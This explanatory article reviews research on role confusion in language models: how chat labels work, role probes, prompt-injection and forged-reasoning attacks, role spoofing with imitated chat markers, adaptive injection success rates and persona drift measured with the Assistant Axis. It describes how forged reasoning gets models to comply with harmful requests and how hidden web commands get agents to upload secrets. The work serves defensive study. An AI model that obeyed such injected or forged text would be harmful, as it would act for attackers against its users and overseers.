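# Role confusion and the stability of a language model's assistant character

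## Role labels, the assistant character and the proposed link between them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes the probability of each possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Developers turn such a model into a chat product like ChatGPT or Claude by placing markers in the text to show who is speaking and training the model to write the lines of one speaker, a helpful assistant.

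Role labels and the assistant character can both fail. In prompt injection, a model obeys text from a source with little authority, such as a web page, as if it came from a source with more, such as the user. In character drift, which most papers call persona drift, a model moves away from its assistant character during a conversation. Work published in 2026 raised the possibility that both failures have the same cause. The model may keep only a weak internal record of who wrote which words, which could lead it to follow instructions in a stranger's text and to change character in response to that text.

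### How a chat becomes one string

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, gives an example in which a developer supplies two messages. The first has the role "system" and contains an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. The second has the role "user" and contains a question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. A chat template, which is a formatting script that comes with the model, joins the messages in order into a single string. It puts a marker before each message to show whose turn it is and another after it to end the turn. The string finishes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there with the pirate's reply. Without that last marker, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of answering it.

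These markers are role labels. Formats differ between models, but the string always holds the whole conversation, including the assistant's earlier replies. For agents, which are models that operate tools such as a web browser, the string also includes the tools' output. For reasoning models, it includes a labelled section for working through a problem before answering. The model has only this string and its trained weights to work from, so if someone rewrites an earlier reply, the model has no separate record of the original.

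Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, trace role labels to a formatting trick. Around 2020, a model that received "What is 1+1?" might well have continued with "What is 2+2?", so people typed "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, and the model filled in an answer. ChatGPT turned these words into markers that software inserts and users cannot type. Engineers added labels for tools and reasoning as they needed them, and nobody designed any of the labels as a security boundary.

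### Authority, trust and identity

The labels now carry at least three kinds of information, and of these, developers have defined authority the most precisely. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues formalised an instruction hierarchy, which ranks sources so that a model follows the higher one when instructions conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, defines a message's role as its source and derives the message's authority from that role. System messages outrank developers' messages, which outrank users' messages. Tool output, quoted text and the assistant's own messages have no authority. A model may use the information on a web page but should ignore any command there unless a higher-ranking source has delegated authority to it.

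Developers train models to respect this ranking. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset, gives the model rules that a program can check, such as keeping a password secret, along with a lower-ranked message meant to make the model break them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) puts one text-processing instruction in the system message and another in the user's, then swaps them to make a second example, so that the right answer depends only on the labels.

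*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that on average they upheld system instructions against users 84.6% of the time, but users' instructions against tool output only 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, and a model that did well against users did not necessarily do well against tools. These scores measure only behaviour, so they don't show why a model obeyed the wrong source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), which sets out the role-confusion theory, points out that the model may have mistaken the source, or may have identified it correctly and ignored the ranking of sources.

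Trust is separate from authority. Under OpenAI's scheme, the assistant's earlier messages have no authority as instructions, but the next reply still has to build on them. A model has to trust its reasoning even more, because reasoning would be useless if the model had to re-derive every conclusion before acting on it. The reasoning label therefore marks text to rely on, unlike the user and tool labels, which mark text that may be hostile.

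Identity is the least formal of the three. Ye and colleagues write that "past assistant text sets future persona". If the earlier turns under the assistant label are written in pirate speech, the next one probably will be too. But a label shows only the source that the software assigned, which may not be the true author. For example, OpenAI allows developers to submit assistant messages that the model never wrote.

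### The assistant character

During pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict books, news articles, code and forum threads. Many of these involve people, and predicting them well requires some representation of what those people want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a woman asks a former colleague for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on both what he wants and what she doesn't know. A model that has learned to predict such stories can write a very large number of different characters.

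Early developers got the model to play one of these characters, an assistant, without further training. In 2021, Askell and colleagues began the prompt with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, and the model continued in the same manner. Post-training, the second stage, makes the character durable. Developers train the model on dialogues, adjusting its weights to make helpful, accurate assistant replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to Marks and colleagues, this refines the assistant character and leaves the model still able to write the others.

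Training may shift a model's estimate of what sort of character the assistant is. Some of the best evidence for this account comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The model also began to express a wish to harm people. This broader change did not appear when the requests in the training data were changed to ask explicitly for insecure code. A learned coding habit alone would not easily explain the difference, but a shift in the model's estimate of the assistant's character could, because writing insecure code suggests malice only when nobody asked for it. The account's proponents acknowledge that it may be incomplete. They also note that interpretability methods may find representations left over from pre-training more easily than new ones, which would bias the evidence in the account's favour.

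If the assistant is one character among many, a model can stop playing it. Users may ask for a role-play, or a system message may assign another persona, and both are ordinary uses. Drift is a departure from the assistant character that nobody requested. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses an argument by the essayist nostalgebraist that developers never defined the assistant coherently, so the model fills in an underspecified fictional character from patterns in its training. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the open models in its work on the Assistant Axis as "only loosely tethered" to the assistant character. The axis measures how assistant-like a model's internal state is.

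### Activations, directions, probes and steering

Researchers study how a model represents a speaker by examining the model's activations. When a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a vector *h*. Many properties of the text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this vector space. If *w* is such a direction, the dot product *w · h* measures how strongly the property is present at that token. A simple way to find a direction is to average the activations for texts with the property and subtract the average for texts without it.

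A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations. In real chats, role labels correlate with writing style (users ask questions, reasoning sounds like reasoning), so a role probe trained on them might detect only style. Ye and colleagues avoid this by wrapping identical web text in each role label and training a linear classifier to tell the copies apart. The resulting probe gives the probability of each role for every token.

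A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers investigate that with steering. They add a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h* while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights, as with Askell's fourteen conversations. It requires no access to the model's internals. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, who identified directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. They found that training data, system prompts and examples in the input could all move a model along these directions. Text can therefore change a model's character even when the model doesn't mistake who wrote it.

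### The persona-bleed conjecture

The main finding of Ye and colleagues concerns prompt injection. In the models they probed, text that sounds like one role is represented internally as that role, even when it is labeled as another. In an appendix, they extend the idea to character. They write that system instructions and earlier assistant text should determine a model's persona, and that a product page fetched by an agent should not. But if the model doesn't fully separate roles, the page's enthusiastic tone might make its persona more enthusiastic. The assistant might then be more willing to recommend the product, even though the page contained no command.

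Ye and colleagues present the proposed link as speculation and say they did not validate it empirically. Their companion essay mentions some early testing but gives no figures. Text about cockroaches on food product pages did not make agents buy less, although the researchers could shift traits such as trust and scepticism. They also leave open whether the effect would be the same as in-context learning.

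That question poses a problem for the conjecture. An enthusiastic product page sounds like advertising and not much like a chat assistant's earlier replies, and style was the dominant cue in the probe results. So there is no strong reason to expect the model to represent the page as assistant text, which role confusion in the strict sense would require. On a looser reading of the conjecture, closer to the original wording, the model represents the page as tool output but is still influenced by its tone. A better internal record of the speaker would not prevent that unless the model also used the record to limit the page's influence.

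### Who wrote the text, and who is answering

Who wrote a piece of text and which character is answering are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Role labels officially identify the author of each stretch of the input. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the question of authorship by placing the same message under the assistant, user and system labels and comparing the activations. The labels don't identify which character is answering, because the assistant label is the same whether the model answers as a polite helper or a pirate.

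In February 2026, an agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced the failure to the surrounding software, which had included the description of Paul in the system prompt on the first turn of a session but left it out afterwards, while keeping the conversation history. In later experiments, none of the 20 sessions that received the description on every turn failed. Of the 40 sessions that received it only once and then went through one or more automated status checks, 37 failed. But the agent kept answering as Paul in all 20 sessions where a conversation with a person, with many references to the persona, came before the first turn without the description.

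Some failed agents returned to normal conversation after the user corrected them. The experimenter then asked 18 of them who was speaking. Only one answered as Paul, and most of the others called themselves Claude. In the control group, all 17 answered as Paul. These counts use categories that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed. Under the original categories, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

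Paul's earlier messages all carried the assistant label, so the recorded author had not changed even though the character answering had. Who the model thinks wrote a message may still affect which character it answers as, and vice versa. One agent dismissed the user's correction as part of a conversation between the user and Paul, treating an exchange under its own label as someone else's. The study examined replies, not activations, so it doesn't show whether the model's internal record of the speaker had also changed.

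### Three hypotheses

A weak role encoding, meaning a faint or unreliable internal record of each token's labelled source, may cause both prompt injection and character drift. Prompt injection would succeed when the model represents tool text as the user's. The character would drift when the model represents the words of a user or a web page as partly its own, so that its next reply continues from a mixture of speakers. If this hypothesis is right, role probes should detect such misreadings in ordinary conversations before the character drifts, and strengthening the role encoding while changing nothing else should steady the character even when there is no attacker. A correlation across models between injection resistance and a stable character would be much weaker evidence, because a developer who trains carefully against injection probably trains carefully for character too.

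*Separate failures.* The character may instead drift even when the model identifies every speaker correctly, in which case fixing one failure would not fix the other. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift without forged text in long coding sessions across 23 models, though some drifted far more than others. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a rival explanation from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who saw significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suspected that the system prompt loses influence as other text accumulates. That would be a different fault from weak role encoding. In a standard chat model, the activations at a token depend only on what came before it, so later messages can compete with the system prompt for influence over the reply but cannot change how its role was encoded. If the two failures do share a cause, the weak role encoding would have to be in the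 later messages.

Role confusion and instability in the assistant character may overlap only when an attacker invents the assistant's own words. In a many-shot attack, the prompt contains a long run of made-up exchanges in which an assistant misbehaves, and the model continues the pattern. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that role confusion builds up over the length of such a prompt. If forgery is the only link, a stronger role encoding should weaken these attacks when the invented exchanges are inside a user's message or a web page, but should have no effect on drift in a conversation where every turn is genuine. It also would not stop a developer from placing invented replies under a real assistant label. The label and the model's internal representation of the role would then agree, so there would be no role confusion to correct. A stronger role encoding might even make this kind of forgery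 more effective, because the model would treat the forged words more fully as its own.

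## How role probes explain prompt injection

Ye and colleagues built role probes to test whether an agent that obeys a command on a web page has misread the command's source or ignored the ranking of sources. If a command inside tool output registers as user text, the model has misread the source.

### Building the probes

Ye and colleagues began with text that belongs to no particular role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two large collections of pre-training text. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the model's own labels for a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. This produced 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens. They ran the model on each sequence and recorded its activations at every token except the labels.

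At each layer, they then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a standard linear classifier for more than two classes. It learns a vector *w*ᵣ and a constant *b*ᵣ for each role *r*. Given the activations *h* at a token, it computes a score for every role and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*P*(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

The sum runs over all roles *s*. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role Userness and define Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness the same way. They call the probability of the reasoning role CoTness, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. Most of their figures are averages over many tokens at a middle layer.

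Many reasoning models put the reasoning section inside the assistant's turn, before the final answer, so a probe might learn to recognise assistant text by its distance from the reasoning marker. To prevent this, the researchers inserted random filler of varying length into the reasoning section before each assistant copy. They added matching filler at the start of the other copies so that no role came systematically later in the sequence.

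A probe trained on real conversations could have learned style alone, because style and label coincide in them. It would then have measured high CoTness in any reasoning-like passage, whatever its label, and would not have shown how the model itself treats labels. Ye and colleagues used real conversations only as a check, accepting a probe if it did well on neutral text it hadn't seen and also identified the roles in ordinary, correctly labelled chats.

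### One conversation, three labellings

The first test used a short chat with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. The model is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. With the correct labels, its reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the assistant's replies.

The researchers then removed every label and ran the same text through the model again. The reasoning still averaged 83% CoTness, even though the probe had learned only how labels affect activations and should have had little left to detect. When they wrapped the whole conversation in a single user label, the reasoning scored 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness, and the assistant's earlier replies scored 92% Assistantness.

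Text written in the style of reasoning therefore shifts the activations in the same direction as the reasoning label, and in this conversation the style had by far the larger effect. Ye and colleagues conclude that both the label and the style activate a single internal feature that the model has for its own reasoning. In a footnote, they claim more cautiously that the two overlap in the linear projection that the probe reads. Two separate features could also overlap there, and the probe could not tell them apart.

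They repeated the test with four open models and 200 conversations from public collections. Each model first rewrote the assistant's replies, so the probes would measure its response to its own style. The researchers then put each conversation under a tool label, which is roughly what happens when an agent reads user-like text on a web page.

| Model | Userness of user text, correct label | Userness of user text, tool label | Assistantness of assistant text, correct label | Assistantness of assistant text, tool label |
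|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

User text under a tool label kept a Userness between 76% and 88%, and its Toolness never reached 20%. The label lowered Userness by 3 to 12 percentage points, but Userness would have been close to zero if the label controlled the representation. The later layers did not correct the error. For system text, position in the sequence was the dominant cue, rather than style.

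These conversations consisted entirely of chat, whereas a real injection is usually a few sentences in a long page. When Ye and colleagues probed 100 actual attacks on an agent, the injected commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. This is still serious role confusion, though much less complete than in the chat conversations.

### Forged reasoning

A model has to rely on its own reasoning, so it might also rely on an attacker's imitation of that reasoning. To test this, Ye and colleagues had a second model write passages in the target model's reasoning style, each concluding that a harmful request was permissible. They put each passage in the user's message with the request. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a standard set of 313 harmful requests.

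Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests under ordinary conditions. With forged reasoning, they complied with about 60% on average. The rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. A similar attack worked on agents asked to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded at most 2% of the time, except against gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

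To test whether the forged passage works because its argument for compliance is persuasive, the researchers replaced that argument with an absurd one, for instance that the request was allowed because of what the user was wearing. The success rate barely changed, at 60% compared with 63% for plausible arguments. If the model were weighing the passage as a stranger's argument, the absurd version should have worked much less often.

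They then had a second model paraphrase each forgery in ordinary prose while keeping its argument, and average success fell from 61% to 10%. Further tests on gpt-oss-20b changed one feature at a time. Turning the fragmentary syntax into normal sentences reduced success from 61% to 26%. Replacing the most characteristic two-word phrase reduced it to 42%, and changing the pronouns reduced it only to 58%. These changes lowered CoTness from 79% to 42%, 65% and 75% respectively.

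### From probe scores to attack success

The forged passages averaged 79% CoTness in gpt-oss-20b, more than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%. The forgeries probably exaggerate the features the model associates with reasoning. In the paraphrased versions, CoTness fell to 29% and Userness rose to 63%, so the model mostly represented them correctly as user text.

Ye and colleagues pooled the 313 forgeries with their 313 paraphrases and sorted all 626 attempts into groups by CoTness. Attacks in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time and those in the highest group 90%, with a nearly steady rise in between. The probe measures CoTness before the model generates anything, so the score predicts whether an attack will succeed.

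An ordinary injection imitates the user, and users have no uniform style that a researcher could add or remove, so the team placed a single command in 212 textual frames. Some frames included a plain statement of who had written the command, others used the message headers of other companies' models, and a set of controls contained no information about its source. The researchers measured Userness only over the command's words, which never changed. Frames that attributed the command to a user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. In 1,000 attempts on an agent, success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

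Userness predicted attack success even in a regression that held the declared role constant. Ye and colleagues ran this regression to check whether frames that mention a user simply make better attacks, whatever the model's internal state. The estimated coefficient was 6.0 (standard error 1.3), so an increase of ten percentage points in Userness would multiply the odds of success by about 1.8.

The perception test used four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, but both curves for attack success come from gpt-oss-20b alone. In their essay on the paper, Ye and colleagues write that every model they tried separates user from assistant text cleanly, but few separate reasoning as well as gpt-oss-20b does. The CoTness results are therefore less likely than the Userness results to carry over to other models.

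### Does the misreading cause the obedience?

A probe score can predict whether an attack succeeds without measuring the cause of its success. A text's style might change both the role the model assigns to it and a separate disposition to comply, so that the two rise and fall together. Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses), raised this objection in a forum post after reproducing the main results on gpt-oss-20b with one consumer graphics card. Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which can show that a patient is sick, but cooling the thermometer doesn't cure the patient.

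Mogford tried to settle the matter by steering. On 16 harmful questions, he added the probe's reasoning direction to the activations without changing the text. CoTness changed, but compliance barely did. Paraphrased forgeries steered up to about 93% CoTness succeeded 25% of the time, while forgeries in the original style with the same CoTness succeeded 75% of the time.

Mogford ran a control that weakens this apparent refutation. He computed a direction from the difference between successful and refused attacks, which should change compliance if any direction does. It also barely changed compliance, so the method may have been too weak to show an effect.

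Mogford then tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Copying activations from the paraphrased forgeries into runs with the original forgeries reduced the success rate from 75% to 25%. But a random disturbance of the same size lowered it as much, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of the role reading. Two other findings count against the causal account. About 95% of the difference between the activations for the original and paraphrased forgeries lay outside the probe's role directions, and CoTness no longer predicted success among forgeries of the same style.

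Charles Ye, the paper's first author, replied on the forum as charlescye. He agreed that the probe directions are downstream measurements of the model's role feature and don't control it. He wrote that the paper's causal claim is about role confusion itself and doesn't depend on the probe direction being the cause. He compared the method to instrumental variables, a technique from economics for studying a cause that researchers can't manipulate directly, in which they find something else that shifts the suspected cause and check whether the outcome also changes.

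In the agent experiment, the frame around the command shifts the role the model perceives. Obedience can't have caused the Userness score, because the model had not yet responded. Ye argues that a hidden cause of both would have to vary with the real labels when the text is constant, respond to false statements about who is speaking, and influence compliance. He says anything that does all this is either role identity or part of it. He concedes that the forged-reasoning experiment is "fuzzier", because paraphrasing changes many things at once.

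The argument has a gap because the frame may affect obedience by routes other than Userness, which would make it an invalid instrument. A message header might raise Userness and separately make the command stand out from the surrounding page. Userness and obedience would then be correlated even if prominence alone caused the obedience. Prominence needn't satisfy Ye's three conditions, because the frame itself is the common cause. Controlling for the declared role reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, since frames that declare the same role also differ in format.

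A later experiment gave more direct evidence by steering gpt-oss-20b's activations during the agent attack. The experimenters recorded the activations for the same command after a frame that attributed it to a user and after one that attributed it to a tool, then used the difference as the steering direction. Without any change to the words, pushing the command's activations toward "user" raised attack success from near zero to almost 80%, and pushing them toward "tool" reduced it to almost zero. The direction may also contain other effects of the two frames, such as prominence, but the experiment makes it unlikely that the role signal has no effect on whether ordinary injections succeed. Whether it affects the success of forged reasoning remains open.

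### Readable signals and effective ones

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the gap between reading a signal and changing behaviour in *Readable Before Actionable*. They defined role as whether the user had authorised a command or only supplied it as material. They gave models the same sentence with a request either to carry it out or to summarise it, and varied the quotation marks independently.

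A probe distinguished live commands from quoted ones in Qwen-2.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.92. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen example of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51. Models can therefore represent whether a command is live or quoted, at least when the input isn't adversarial.

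Yu and colleagues then took pairs of requests that called for different tools and swapped the part of the activations along their role direction. At layers 8 to 16 this never changed which tool the model chose, although the probe could already detect the role there. At layers 18 to 22 it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. This is an odd test of role because both requests were authorised and came from the user, so the direction probably also carries information about the choice of tool. In a separate test on attacks, which is easier to interpret, reducing the activations along the role direction at layer 24 cut attack success from 46% to 26% without changing accuracy on harmless tasks.

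Other internal signals may be closer to the model's final decision. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted five detection methods to the same prompts and compared attacks with 1,000 harmless controls. Their version of the role probe measured Systemness, on the theory that a successful attack makes untrusted text look like a system instruction. The score distinguished successful attacks from the controls with an AUROC of 0.82 on Qwen3.6-35B and 0.80 on Gemma-4-26B. For unsuccessful attacks, the AUROC was 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma.

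A misread role is thus associated with attacks that work, as the theory predicts. But a method that measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Role confusion may be an early step that later draws attention to the injected command, but this result is equally compatible with attention moving for some other reason. The comparison is also loose, because Gupta and Tembey put the untrusted text inside the user's turn rather than under a tool label.

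### Style, structure and newer models

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, combined two kinds of imitation. They wrote the injected text as a user would and surrounded it with text that resembles the chat template's markers. The model receives different input for real and imitated markers, because a real marker is a reserved token and a typed imitation becomes a series of ordinary tokens.

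Edelman and colleagues used malicious tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents. Models refuse some of these tasks even when the real user asks, so an injection can fail either because the model refuses the task itself or because it recognizes that the request didn't come from the user. To separate these two causes, the researchers also gave each task to the model as a genuine user request and compared the success rates.

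| Model | Carried out for the real user | Carried out when injected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

In four of the six models, an injected request had nearly the same authority as a real one. The setup favours the attacker because it allows any text into the tool output, whereas a deployed tool might filter out imitation markers. The results still show that role confusion is not confined to the smaller open models that Ye and colleagues probed.

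Edelman and colleagues asked models directly whether a given snippet had come from a tool, to see which cue mattered more. One version joined several real messages into one, so the content was misleading but there were no false markers. Another used random web text with imitation markers, so the content gave no hint of the speaker. Gemini 3.6 Flash almost never misjudged misleading content but failed on imitation markers. GPT-5.4 made more errors on misleading content than on markers. Style alone therefore does not fully explain these models' errors. Ye and colleagues had already found that borrowed headers raise Userness, so the results extend their theory more than they contradict it.

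Edelman and colleagues also explain why models learn the wrong cues. The correct rule is easy to compute. A model only has to find the most recent real marker and read the role name after it, which a two-layer network could do. But in ordinary training data the real marker, the apparent structure and the style nearly always agree, so a model can identify the speaker almost perfectly from any of them. Training doesn't favour the real marker, which is the secure cue, until someone makes the cues disagree.

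Their work also supports the idea that it matters who the model thinks sent a text. In separate tests, they asked models who had sent each part of a conversation. The models misattributed part of a tool message if and only if it came from an injection that had fooled them. An attacker can make this check unreliable by adding an instruction about how to answer the question. With such an instruction, Gemma 4 31B misattributed almost none of the injections, even though the attacks still worked.

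Linear probes continued to detect those attacks. Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on mock conversations instead of the single messages that Ye and colleagues had used, and got the best results when the messages consisted of random tokens. They call the original probes an "inconsistent interpretability tool", and their version detected injections more reliably than the best of over 100 configurations of the earlier design. The readings depend on how researchers train the probe, which is a reason to treat exact percentages of Userness or CoTness with some caution.

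### Role perception or attack memorization

A model can resist an injection in two ways. With role perception, it identifies the text as tool output and ignores any command there, whatever the wording. With attack memorization, it recognises a familiar kind of attack, such as a request to send a secrets file to a stranger. Ye and colleagues take this distinction from Wang and colleagues and argue that current defences rely mostly on memorization. They note that models with nearly perfect benchmark scores have failed almost every time against people who could revise their attacks.

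Memorization also causes problems for ordinary users. A model that refuses anything resembling a suspicious upload may refuse a user's legitimate request to upload a file. The problem is worse for reasoning, because a model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own has to treat both as suspect.

The leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues think the models do this by detecting that a passage doesn't sound like their own reasoning, which is still a judgement about style. Writing as charlescye, Ye suspects that heavy adversarial training leads models to rely less on their reasoning and on role privileges in general. Written reasoning would then be a poorer guide to what a model will do, making the model harder to monitor. He describes this as an anecdotal impression and gives no measurements.

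Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer toy model on artificial conversations, and it first learned to identify speakers by content. After training against misleading content, it switched to structure, but it treated false markers as real ones. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which had been completely fooled by both misleading content and false markers. Training against misleading content worked on new examples but gave little protection against false markers and none against imitations of Qwen's own format. Training against false markers gave no protection against misleading content. In each case the model handled unfamiliar examples of the type it was trained on, so it had learned more than a list of known attacks, but it still hadn't learned to rely on the real label. The choice between perception and memorization is therefore too simple, because a model can generalise from its training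 and still use a cue that an attacker controls.

### Injection rates in 2026

Developers now report low success rates for prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version. Attacks hidden in content that an agent processes succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time across three versions. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

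Outside tests give higher and much more variable failure rates. *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised agents in 19.6% of runs on average, and that newer or more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 failed 26.3% of the time, compared with 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. In one part of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 9.5% to 12.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 58% to 59%. The attacks there included planting damaging admissions in legal filings. GPT-5.4 failed only 12.6% of the time in *INFUSE*. A single failure rate is therefore of little use for judging a model without a description of the attacks and tasks used.

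Whether the attacker can adapt makes an even larger difference. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 web tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker that could revise its text over up to 64 attempts. The fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With revision, success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. GPT-5.5 resisted the fixed injections best, but the adaptive ones succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sonnet 5. Success rates were lower, at 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5, when the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application rather than give a false answer.

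One would expect this gap if models had learned to recognise known attacks, though repeated attempts explain some of it. Sixty-four independent attempts, each with a 0.49% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 27% of the time. GPT-5.5's rate was well above that, so rewording the attack probably also helped.

### A helpful assistant for the wrong person

A hijacked agent may still be in its assistant character. Besides the AgentDojo tasks, Edelman and colleagues ran a simpler test that drew both the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of ordinary chores, such as forwarding an email or adding a meeting to a calendar. The user asked for one chore, and the attacker asked for another through text in a tool's output that was made to look like the user's. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacker's chore 72.5% of the time, and every other model did so more than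 95% of the time.

An agent needs the same skill and willingness to forward an email for an impostor as for the user. Its mistake is about who its principal is, the person on whose behalf it acts. The AgentDojo results fit this reading. GPT-5.4 declined or failed about half of the malicious tasks when the real user asked, and about half when the request was injected, so it seems to have kept its usual reluctance when hijacked. But these are overall rates, and they don't show whether it turned down the same tasks both times.

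Forged reasoning is harder to classify. When the attack is in a chat message, the request does come from the user, and the model abandons a refusal it would normally give. Its character may have changed, or the same assistant may be acting on a conclusion it wrongly treats as its own. Role probes can't distinguish these cases because they estimate the source of a text, not which character is answering. If the assistant character stays intact during the attack, a separate measurement of it should look normal even while the agent is working for the attacker.

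## How the Assistant Axis measures and steadies the default character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed a measurement of this kind. They recorded a model's activations while it answered as the default assistant and while it played hundreds of other characters, then used the difference between the two sets of activations as a scale. The model's current position on that scale shows how close it is to the default assistant. They worked with three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

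### Persona vectors

The method builds on persona vectors, the directions for single character traits that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. To find one, researchers put questions to the model under two kinds of instruction, one that tells it to display the trait and one that tells it not to. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups of responses. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, give the calculation for a trait *t* at a chosen layer:

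*v*ₜ = (1/|*D*⁺|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*D*⁻|) Σ *h*(*x*)

*D*⁺ is the set of responses that display the trait, and *D*⁻ is the set of responses that don't. Each sum runs over the responses *x* in its set, and *h*(*x*) is the average activation over *x*. Researchers can use the vector to monitor the trait or to strengthen it by steering.

### Mapping 275 characters

Lu and colleagues extended this approach from single traits to whole characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 responses per role.

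A second model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all. The researchers kept full and partial performances as separate groups and dropped roles with too few usable responses. For each remaining group, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

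They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical characters such as a bard, a ghost or a leviathan to professional roles such as an evaluator, a reviewer or a consultant. The roles' positions along it were nearly the same in every model, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were harder to interpret and varied more between models.

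To locate the default assistant, the researchers collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". They measured each component on a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles. The average default response was only 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. These characters therefore differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. The choice of roles may partly explain this, since a list with fewer ghosts and oracles might have produced a different first component. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

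They define the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction:

*v* = *d* − (1/*n*) Σ *r*ᵢ

Here *d* is the average default activation and the *r*ᵢ are the *n* role vectors from full performances. The cosine similarity between this vector and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models because their first component may not concern the assistant.

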